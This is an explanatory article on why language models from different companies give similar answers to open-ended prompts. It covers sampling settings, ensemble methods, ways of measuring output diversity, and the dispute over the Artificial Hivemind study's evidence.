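# Sameness in language model outputs and the limit it sets on ensembles of models

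## Why one might expect several models to give more varied answers

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. When asked an open question, one with many acceptable answers, these models tend to give the same few answers. This happens both when one model is asked repeatedly and when models from different companies are asked. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models the prompt "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." eight times each, always in a new conversation, with no further instructions and with a setting that lets chance affect the reply. Although hundreds of trees would have been correct, 95% of the roughly 840 replies were "oak".

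That result looks bad for anyone who hopes to get varied answers by consulting many models. Still, at least two companies have built products on that hope, and there is a sensible argument for it, which starts from how a model arrives at an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a token that marks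 the end.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt, a model has a distribution over complete answers, and each request samples one answer from it. When the model immediately gives a one-word answer, the probability of that answer depends almost entirely on a single token.

Software could always choose the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, a method called greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, and that the same prompt always produces the same text. Purely random drawing can produce strange sentences, because there are so many odd tokens that one is drawn fairly often, even though each is improbable. Two settings let users choose a balance between these extremes.

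Temperature is a number, τ, by which the software divides every token's score before it computes the probabilities. If u is a token's score, its probability becomes exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and higher values spread it more evenly.

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tokens. The software sorts the tokens from likeliest to least likely, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold p, discards everything below that point and draws from what remains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the common default. The size of the surviving set depends on the model's confidence: as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains, it widens when the probabilities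 are flat and shrinks when they are peaked. Software typically applies the temperature before the cut-off, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), so the two settings interact. The textbook's four-word example shows how:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Tokens left after a top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
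| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 4 |

"All" ranks first in every row. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their order, so a higher temperature makes the top token less dominant but never moves another token into first place. Top-p can limit variety further. If a model gives "oak" a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 leaves "oak" as the only candidate, and repeated requests will never produce a different tree.

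The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The other three stages are called post-training. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one of which a person or another model has preferred, and makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Developers make their own choices at every stage, so their models could end up giving the highest probability to different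 answers.

### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

A figure like 95% for "oak" combines within-model repetition and cross-model similarity. Within-model repetition means that a single model gives similar answers when asked the same thing many times. Cross-model similarity means that different models give similar answers to the same prompt. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) also distinguishes "intra-model" from "inter-model" convergence. In both cases, output diversity here means difference in content, so "Oak" and "I'd go with an oak" count as the same answer.

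Repetition within a model and similarity between models can each occur without the other. Suppose each of a hundred models names the same tree every time, but no two models name the same one. Each model is repetitive, yet asking all hundred yields a hundred different trees. Now suppose that every model draws evenly from the same list of a hundred trees. No single model is repetitive, but asking a hundred models once each has no advantage over asking one model a hundred times. Similarity between models therefore weakens the case for using several, while repetition within each model does not.

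### When difference is worth having

Dhingra argues that whether variation in a model's outputs is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. Separating three kinds of task helps in deciding whether to consult several models.

*Single-answer tasks* have one correct response, or very few. Dhingra's example is the capital of France, where any answer other than "Paris" is wrong. Several models can help here by agreeing. Researchers who combine search engines have long relied on the chorus effect, which is that a document returned by many systems is more likely to be relevant. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) applies the idea to language models by counting their votes. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes, because the wrong votes are then split among different answers and are less likely to outnumber the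 correct ones.

*Coverage tasks* have more than one valid answer, and the user wants a good spread of them. Some have only a few. Dhingra notes that "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two correct answers, Joe Biden up to 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards, and a reply that gives only one of them is incomplete. Others have many, such as listing treatment options for chronic pain or possible topics for a research project. Mathematics has coverage tasks too. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the different kinds of proof that models offer for Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about prime numbers. Repeating an answer on a coverage task does no direct harm, because the answer is still valid, but it uses a turn that could have supplied a missing one.

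*Uniqueness tasks* reward only answers that nobody else gives. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) illustrates them with the word game Scattergories. Players get a letter and a category, and they score only if they write something that fits both and that no other player wrote. For a fish beginning with S, "salmon" and "swordfish" are both correct, but "snapper" may be the better choice because fewer people will think of it. The similar parlour game Categories, as described in *The Participation Game* (2023), gives two points for a unique word and one for a shared word. Raghavan uses Scattergories to represent markets such as marketing, creative writing and art, where a piece of work loses value as more competitors produce something like it.

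In a strict uniqueness task, a good answer scores nothing if another player also gives it. If two players each copied a reply at random from Parikh's pool of trees, both would write "oak" about nine times in ten, and neither would score. Marking answers one at a time cannot reveal this problem, because "oak" gets full marks every time. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises existing tests of language models for looking at each output in isolation and so failing to penalise sameness. The essay proposes tasks that compare outputs with one another, such as giving a model a list of existing ideas and asking for something as different from them as possible.

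### Ensembles and the ways of using them

An ensemble is a group of models that receive the same task and whose outputs are then pooled, selected from or merged. Researchers also use the word more broadly. *MArgE* (2025), a paper on checking factual claims, sorts ensemble methods by when the combining happens. Before generation, a router can send each prompt to the model that seems best suited to it. During generation, software can blend several models' predictions as the text is written. After generation, software can pool, select from or merge the finished answers. Routing gives the user one model's answer, so it doesn't add variety on any single prompt. Most of what follows concerns methods that use finished answers.

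The simplest way to use finished answers is to pool them, keeping them all except perhaps duplicates. Selecting means choosing one, by a vote or with a model as judge. Merging means having a model write a new answer from the candidates. In debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) lists well-known examples of these methods. Universal Self-Consistency has a model select among free-form candidates, LLM-Blender ranks and fuses the outputs of different models, and mixture-of-agents also combines several generations.

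Several of these four methods work best on tasks with a single right answer. *MArgE* lists debate among the methods for making outputs more consistent and reliable, which is useful when there is a right answer but much less clearly so in a brainstorm. Pooling is the only one of the four that is sure to keep every distinct answer the models produced, so it is the fairest way to test for variety.

Commercial products mix these methods. Microsoft's Copilot research tool has a feature called Model Council, which runs GPT and Claude models in parallel on the same question. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a feature of the same name that combines several models' replies into one answer. The trade outlet CIOL says that users doing research and verification with it can move faster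 when the models agree and should dig deeper when they don't. AINews also lists creative brainstorming among the feature's uses, on the grounds that it draws on different models' strengths. These two uses call for opposite results, since agreement reassures a user who is checking a fact but gives a user who is collecting ideas the same one several times.

### The premise and what it requires

People who use an ensemble to generate ideas assume that more models bring more perspectives. Raghavan illustrates this with a game of Scattergories in which Alice notices that her opponent, Bob, is getting his answers from ChatGPT. If she uses ChatGPT too, she may give the same answers as Bob, and neither will score. She opens a different chatbot instead, expecting its answers to be slightly different.

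Raghavan turns Alice's intuition into the hypothesis that, however a user words a given request, one model's answers vary less than answers from different models. One reason to believe this is that developers train their models on somewhat different data, which should lead to some disagreement where no single answer is correct. Developers also try to make each model respond the same way to differently worded versions of a question, which reduces what Alice could gain by rephrasing. The formal version assumes that each model has a fixed ranking of the possible answers to a request. Prompts and settings can make the top answer more or less dominant, much as temperature does with tokens, but they cannot change the order. Raghavan calls this assumption stylised, and it is clearly too strong for very detailed prompts. If it is roughly right, though, a user can get a different ranking only by using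 a different model.

Models' abilities are uneven, or "jagged": a model can be excellent at one problem and poor at the next. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests that if models also differ in how they approach creative problems, a system that combines them might outdo any single member. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test built around marketing ideas, applies similar reasoning to the choice of members and predicts that a model whose responses differ greatly from the others' will widen the range of options.

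The expected gain in variety depends on the models' answer distributions. Raghavan's hypothesis, that models differ more from each other than each differs from itself, can be true even if both differences are tiny. If every model returns "oak" 96% of the time and otherwise returns a tree particular to that model, switching models does bring in new trees, as Alice expected, but the pool is still almost entirely oak. For an ensemble to be worth much, its members have to put a substantial share of their probability on different answers.

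Those answers also have to differ from one another. If every model that avoids "oak" returns "maple", a hundred models name only two trees. Each added model has to give an answer that no model already in the group gives, which gets harder as the group grows. The new answers must also be valid, since a model that replies "rose" raises the number of distinct answers without naming a tree. For a fair comparison, ten answers from ten models should beat ten answers from one good model, because asking the same model again is usually easier.

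Where these conditions fail, the ensemble reaches a diversity ceiling, which is a limit on the number of distinct valid answers it gives or on a score that rewards them. The ceiling comes from overlap among the members' answers and is separate from any limit on how many valid answers the question has. If the question asks for a tree, hundreds of answers are valid, but if the models together put nearly all their probability on five, the count will stall at around five. It usually keeps rising slowly after that, because random sampling occasionally produces a rare tree. How soon the count flattens depends on how much probability the members place on the same answers, and probability theory can make this relationship exact. In a game like Scattergories, where each model is scored separately, adding a model can lower the total score, because a new player that repeats another's unique answer scores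 nothing and cancels the other's point.

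## How the diversity of outputs is measured

Researchers count an ensemble's answers in several ways, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether it has reached a diversity ceiling. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the variety of a model's answers to one prompt from the variety of its writing across many prompts. Only the first matters for an ensemble whose members all get the same question, so each measure below applies to a set of answers to a single prompt.

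The example throughout is a set of ten replies to a request to name a tree: seven "oak", two "maple" and one "baobab".

### Word overlap

The simplest measures compare words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the share of n-grams in the answers that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

The ten replies contain three different words, so their distinct-1 is 0.3.

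Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a score for machine translations that rises with the number of n-grams a translation shares with a reference. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (2021) explains that self-BLEU scores each answer against the other answers and takes the average, so a low value means high diversity. In the example, each "oak" and "maple" matches at least one other answer and scores 1, while "baobab" scores 0, which gives an average of 0.9. Five "oak" and five "maple" would get 1.0, the same as ten "oak", because an answer scores 1 if it matches any other answer. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes a version that compares answers in pairs. It gives 0.49 for the example, since 22 of the 45 pairs match. Self-BLEU figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

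Distinct-n has a similar problem, because it tends to fall as the amount of text grows. A hundred replies in the same proportions would have a distinct-1 of 0.03 instead of 0.3. If the ten replies were full sentences, such as "I'd go with an oak" or "I'd go with a maple", distinct-1 would be 0.16, although the trees are the same.

More basically, differences in wording are a poor guide to differences in content. Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write sets of replies to a prompt. Some sets had varied content and others repeated a single point, but the workers were encouraged to vary the wording in both. One worker, replying to someone who asked what they had missed in the first 20 minutes, wrote in five different ways that nothing much had happened. Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but distinct-n could not.

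### Average similarity between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n answers with vectors x₁ to xₙ, the mean pairwise similarity is:

mean similarity = sum of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

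Subtracting the mean pairwise similarity from 1 gives the mean pairwise distance. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most commonly used embedding-based measure of diversity.

Suppose an embedding model gives any two different trees a similarity of 0.7, since both words name trees. The example then has a mean similarity of 0.85, and ten different trees would still have a mean of 0.70. A figure like 0.85 therefore means little without knowing what clearly different answers to the same prompt would score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute a well-known threshold of 0.8 for this reason in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

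Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that averages over pairs also become insensitive as diversity grows. Suppose the answers name several trees equally often, and any two different trees count as completely dissimilar. If each answer is also paired with itself, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 for two trees and 0.75 for four. Going from 50 trees to 100 only raises it from 0.98 to 0.99.

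### The effective number

The effective number measures diversity by counting groups of answers. An evaluator first decides which answers count as the same, then calculates each group's share p of all answers. The Shannon entropy of the shares is H = −Σ p ln p, and the effective number is exp(H).

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80, and exp(0.80) is about 2.2. The ten replies are thus as diverse as if they named about 2.2 trees equally often. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population. If n species are equally common, that number is n. A hundred replies in the example's proportions would also score about 2.2.

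The Gini–Simpson index uses the same shares and equals 1 − Σ p². *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) interprets it as the probability that two random draws belong to different types. In the example it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, so two independent draws would name different trees 46% of the time.

Ecologists use a family of effective numbers, called Hill numbers, that differ in how much weight they give to rare groups. The order-0 number counts every group equally and is 3 for the example. Order 1 is the exponential of the entropy, or 2.2. Order 2 is 1 ÷ 0.54, or 1.9. The highest order depends only on the share of the most common answer and is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.4. A reported "effective number" should include its order.

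All of these measures depend on how answers are grouped. If "white oak" counts as a separate answer from "oak", the number goes up. Grouping also ignores degrees of difference, so "maple" and "baobab" count as equally different from "oak". And ten replies can't reveal more than ten groups, so a small sample understates the diversity of a very diverse model.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score keeps the idea of an effective number but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. The user chooses a function that gives any two answers a similarity, with 1 for identical ones. The similarities of all pairs among n answers fill an n × n table, K. After dividing every entry by n, one computes the eigenvalues λ of the table, which describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of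 the shares:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If the similarity is 1 for the same tree and 0 for different trees, the example's eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and seven zeros, and the Vendi Score is 2.2, the same as the effective number. If different trees have a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues become 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, and the score drops to 1.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers.

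Longer texts on one subject usually have high similarities, which sharply lower the score. If sixteen texts all have the same similarity s to one another, the table has one large eigenvalue, (1 + 15s)/16, and fifteen small ones of (1 − s)/16 each. With s = 0.91, these are 0.916 and 0.0056. The entropy is then 0.52, and the score, which is its exponential, is about 1.7, so the sixteen texts count as fewer than two.

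In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models from ten families for a reading of each of fifteen invented psychotherapy cases. The Vendi Score for the sixteen readings of each case averaged 1.69, and the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.91.

Texts that express different ideas can still have similar embeddings, so a score of 1.69 doesn't mean the models had only 1.69 ideas between them. Schaeffer and colleagues, using a different embedding model, found a median similarity of about 0.70 between replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Sixteen texts with a uniform similarity of 0.7 would score only 3.9. A better comparison is with one model run repeatedly on the same case, which scored 1.43 in the psychotherapy study. Using sixteen models therefore added only a little diversity.

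### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the measures to the example and to two other sets of ten. Measures that need a similarity value use 0.7 for any two different trees.

| Measure | 7 oak, 2 maple, 1 baobab | 5 oak, 5 maple | Ten different trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Self-BLEU against all other answers | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
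| Chance that two draws differ | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Effective number | 2.2 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Vendi Score | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Every measure ranks the set of ten different trees as the most diverse. Mean similarity and the chance that two draws differ rank the even split between oak and maple second, while the other measures rank the set with a baobab second.

Su and colleagues explain such conflicts by dividing diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. The baobab adds variety, and the even split has better balance.

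Su and colleagues tested which components of diversity 21 embedding-based measures respond to. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one component increased, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. No measure responded to one component alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, the mean pairwise distance correlated with the true order only about half as well, on average, as on simulated data. The best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88 and the Vendi Score 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against the mean pairwise distance and rank the Vendi Score second for general use. That advice may not carry over fully to ensembles, since the sentences covered many topics, whereas answers to one prompt lie much closer together. Some measures also did better or worse when the embedding model changed.

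Eigenvalue-based measures can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about twelve topics from fifteen models. "Time" was the least diverse topic by average similarity within each model, but among the most diverse by effective rank, which applies the Vendi formula to the answers' spread around their average. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and the little variation that remained went in many directions. Effective rank counts these directions regardless of how small the variation is.

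### NoveltyBench: counting answers that a user would find different

Bad answers can easily look diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that a random set of sentences can seem diverse in both form and content. Even a few broken texts can distort a measurement. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that 78 of their 7,160 texts were failures, such as endlessly repeated characters or text in the wrong language. Removing them cut the unexplained variance in each text's distance from the others by more than 90%.

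*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) rewards an answer only if it is both new and good. It has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, in four categories: randomness ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers, creative writing, and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 are real requests to ChatGPT that GPT-4o selected as open to different answers.

The test groups answers by functional equivalence. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier, a small language model called DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them. Software then takes a model's answers in order and uses the classifier to compare each with one randomly chosen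 member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The measure, distinctₖ, is the number of groups among k answers. It would be 3 for the ten trees.

To include quality, Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who reads the answers one by one and, after each, asks for another with probability p, the user's patience. They set p at 0.8. The score is:

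utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹uᵢ, summed over only those answers i that start a new group

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, as scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would find a response. Repeats add nothing, and later answers count for less because fewer users get that far. The fraction in front scales the total so that a model scores 10 if all its answers are new and have quality 10. If every tree in the example had quality 10, the set would score between 3.0 and 5.5, depending on how early "maple" and "baobab" appeared. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score, diversity coverage, that ignores the order of the answers.

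Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, at a temperature of 1, from twenty models that are now several generations old. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, 1.76. Small models averaged more, with 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B and 5.66 for Gemma 2 2B. Within a family, the smaller models were usually more diverse, but Llama 3.1 405B gave more distinct answers than Llama 3.3 70B. The order changes on utility, which also counts quality: Gemma 2 2B came first with 4.63, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

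Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts the team had written. Their eight answers were more varied than eight from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Rewording the prompt or asking for unique answers helped the models only slightly. When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as the researchers'. So the models could produce other answers but rarely did when they couldn't see their earlier ones.

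These counts depend on the classifier's accuracy. The paper's main text reports 79% accuracy on 100 held-out pairs, while an appendix reports 71%, though both give an F1 score of 0.811. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are right with the share of true matches found. Liu and colleagues tested the classifier on 100 pairs from another set of prompts and found a higher accuracy (88%) but a lower F1 (0.735). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 89% accuracy on 200 examples for a separate classifier that compares solutions to mathematics problems.

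Errors of this size can add up, because the software makes many comparisons for each set. Suppose the classifier got one comparison in five wrong, independently each time. It would then sort ten equivalent answers into about 2 groups on average, and ten completely different answers into about 5.5. The published averages span a wider range, from 1.76 to 6.74, so the real errors must be somewhat less harmful, perhaps because near-copies are easy to recognise. Still, a gap as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 1B is much more reliable than a difference of a few tenths.

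### Diversity within models, between models and in total

Each NoveltyBench score measures a single model. One could apply any of the same measures to an ensemble by pooling its members' answers, but the combined score wouldn't show where the diversity comes from.

Schaeffer and colleagues borrow three measures from ecologists, who report a forest's diversity within each plot (alpha), between plots (beta), and across the whole forest (gamma). With models in place of plots, a low alpha means that a model repeats itself, and a low beta means that different models give similar outputs.

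Suppose the shares in the tree example describe the combined answers of ten models. Seven models might always say "oak", two always "maple" and one always "baobab". Or each model might choose at random, saying "oak" 70% of the time, "maple" 20% and "baobab" 10%. In both cases, two answers drawn from the pool have a 0.46 chance of differing, but the diversity is entirely between models in the first case and entirely within models in the second.

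For average dissimilarity the split is exact. Let Q be the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs of answers, counting each answer's pairing with itself. If every model contributes the same number of answers, then:

Q(total) = Q(within) + Q(between)

Q(within) is the average of the models' own Q values. Q(between) is the mean squared distance from each model's centre, which is the average of its vectors, to the centre of the whole pool. For Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors, the total was 0.341, of which 0.191 was within models and 0.150, or 44%, was between models.

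Only the between-model part of the diversity justifies using an ensemble, because repeatedly sampling one model gives the within-model part. Even when the models differ from each other, their pooled output may be no more varied than that of the most varied model. The study of news text mentioned above measured the entropy of the grammatical constructions that several older models used. The pooled output had an entropy of 3.265, slightly less than the 3.284 of the most varied model alone, because the less varied models diluted it.

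Even when much of the measured diversity lies between models, the models may not have different ideas, because embeddings also reflect how a reply is structured. On the topic of time, five of the fifteen models often offered several metaphors where the others gave one. Dhingra distinguishes having several views within one response from variety across responses. A measure that treats each reply as a single item mixes the two.

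### Content, form and length

Researchers can test how far similarity scores reflect content by comparing them with human judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses, with three ratings per pair. The raters first judged overall similarity, then separately judged how alike the responses were in meaning and in form. Meaning affected the overall judgement most, but form also had an independent effect.

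Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. The correlation rose to 0.606 when Qiu and colleagues used the same embedding model to match the two responses sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of form was only 0.140, which was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similarly modest result for ideas. When one pair of responses shared an idea and another did not, cosine similarity was higher for the first pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

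Differences in length can distort any comparison between models or prompts. Distinct-n tends to fall as answers get longer, because common words recur. Embedding similarity seems less affected, since its correlation with similarity in length was only 0.075 in Qiu and colleagues' data. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for the problem when they reworded their metaphor prompts to get more varied replies. The median length under the new prompts ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original. The prompt that raised diversity most gave the shortest replies, so length could not explain the gain.

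Differences in wording can also make a sampling setting look more useful than it is. Tevet and Berant found that n-gram measures rose reliably with temperature but were poor at detecting differences in content. They concluded that temperature mostly changes a model's phrasing. Their experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, but the warning applies to any diversity test that counts only words.

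Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Each model gave at least 30 usable responses to each of 279 open-ended prompts. For every measure they calculated the average distance D between responses from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs across all prompts and models. They combined the three into a score:

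N = (D(random) − D(between models)) ÷ (D(random) − D(within a model))

N is 1 if the outputs of two models differ no more than the outputs of one model differ from each other, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs do. The models' responses were similar in meaning but differed in wording. Embedding similarity gave an N of 0.905, the highest of the 25 measures, based on distances of 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model. Sentence-by-sentence matching gave 0.805. BLEU, which compares exact wording, gave 0.341, and comparing how responses open and close gave 0.115 and 0.101.

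An N of 0.905 somewhat overstates the sameness. Random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they are bound to be far apart in meaning, which pushes N towards 1. By the raw distances, responses from different models were 74% further apart than responses from the same model. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a way to rank the measures, not as an absolute amount of similarity. In that ranking, the models differ least in meaning, so an ensemble has less to offer users who want new ideas than users who want different phrasings of one idea, for example for a slogan.

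The choice of measure affects whether models appear to be growing more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while the distance between models grew on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% over the period, which suggests convergence, but sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. The models were fairly small, their sizes varied from year to year, and all the prompts were in English, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems.

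## The Artificial Hivemind study and the dispute over its evidence

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presented the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. The study used embeddings to measure how similar the answers from more than 70 models were. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper one of its four best paper awards, and the selection committee wrote that the effect raised "serious concerns" about human creativity and independent thinking.

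In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published their reanalysis, which draws partly on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect, not that models are diverse. On 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of the study with more cautious wording on several of the disputed points.

### Prompts and similarity scores

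To test models on requests that people really make, Jiang and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They kept short English requests to GPT-4 models, leaving out any flagged in WildChat as toxic or harmful. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of the remaining 37,426 requests as open-ended. The resulting collection, Infinity-Chat, includes requests for a joke about electric vehicles, a smartwatch feature for older people and "a metaphor involving time".

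To check the sorting, the researchers showed 100 of the prompts to three people each. Majorities judged 89 of them open-ended, but the raters often disagreed about how open the prompts were. Raters judged that a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers in 35% of the ratings and fewer than three in 19%. Some prompts allow little variation. One asks for an explanation of computational irreducibility suitable for a five-year-old, and two good explanations of the same concept will probably resemble each other more than two good jokes would.

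For the main experiment, each model answered 100 of the prompts 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues embedded the answers with a small OpenAI model and computed the cosine similarities between them. They concentrated on 25 models, chosen for size or strength, and put the results for the rest in an appendix.

The researchers first measured how much each model repeats itself, by averaging the similarity over all pairs of its 50 answers to each prompt. Among the 25 main models, that average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. That share fell to about 70% over the full list of models, because the list includes many small models that repeat themselves less. It was 92% for Qwen-Max, 39% for Llama 3.2 1B and 20% for Qwen2 0.5B. Answers to more open prompts were only slightly less similar. Similarity averaged 0.800 on prompts where at least one rater saw more than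 20 reasonable answers, compared with 0.837 on the other prompts.

Second, the average similarity between two main models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and sometimes two models returned exactly the same text. The table gives the averages for four of the larger models, with each model's similarity to itself on the diagonal.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
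|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o's answers were closer to those of DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, than to those of either American rival. But every model in the table gave answers that were more similar to each other than to any other model's. If distance is one minus similarity, two answers from different models in this group were on average 73% further apart than two from the same model.

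Rewording a prompt had less effect than switching models. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts and collected answers from 42 models. Similarity averaged 0.821 among answers to the original wording and 0.781 between those answers and answers to the paraphrases, a drop of 0.04. Switching between the four models in the table lowered similarity by about 0.10. The two comparisons cover different prompts and models, but they support Raghavan's hypothesis that a user gets more variety from switching models than from rewording a prompt.

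### One dominant metaphor for time

The study's most famous figure plots 1,250 answers to the prompt about time, 50 from each of the main models. Jiang and colleagues drew it using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and kept the first two directions. The plot shows a large group of answers around the idea that time is a river and a smaller one around the idea that time is a weaver. The critics quote the study as saying that the answers "form just two primary clusters".

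Schaeffer and colleagues object that a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variation. In the 2,150 answers they received from 43 models, the first two directions accounted for only 18% to 19% of that variation. Clustering methods that used many more dimensions usually found more than two groups, but the number varied widely. One method found 42 and another found 4, and some deliberately coarse settings returned exactly two.

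In a more direct test that didn't use embeddings, the critics had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record everything the answer compared time to. They did this for the original answers and for 750 new ones, 50 from each of fifteen mostly newer models.

| Time compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
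| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| A river, among answers with only one comparison | 85.1% | 92.0% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several comparisons. In the new set, 132 answers offered a list of metaphors instead of choosing one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. The last row therefore better shows what a user gets when a model gives a single metaphor.

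The labels contradict the two-cluster description, since there is no second large group. But this doesn't help anyone building an ensemble, because one dominant metaphor leaves less variety than two equally common ones. If 85% of single-metaphor answers use a river, two answers drawn at random will both use it 72% of the time. With two equally common metaphors, they would match only half the time. The effective number of comparisons in the new single-metaphor answers is 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

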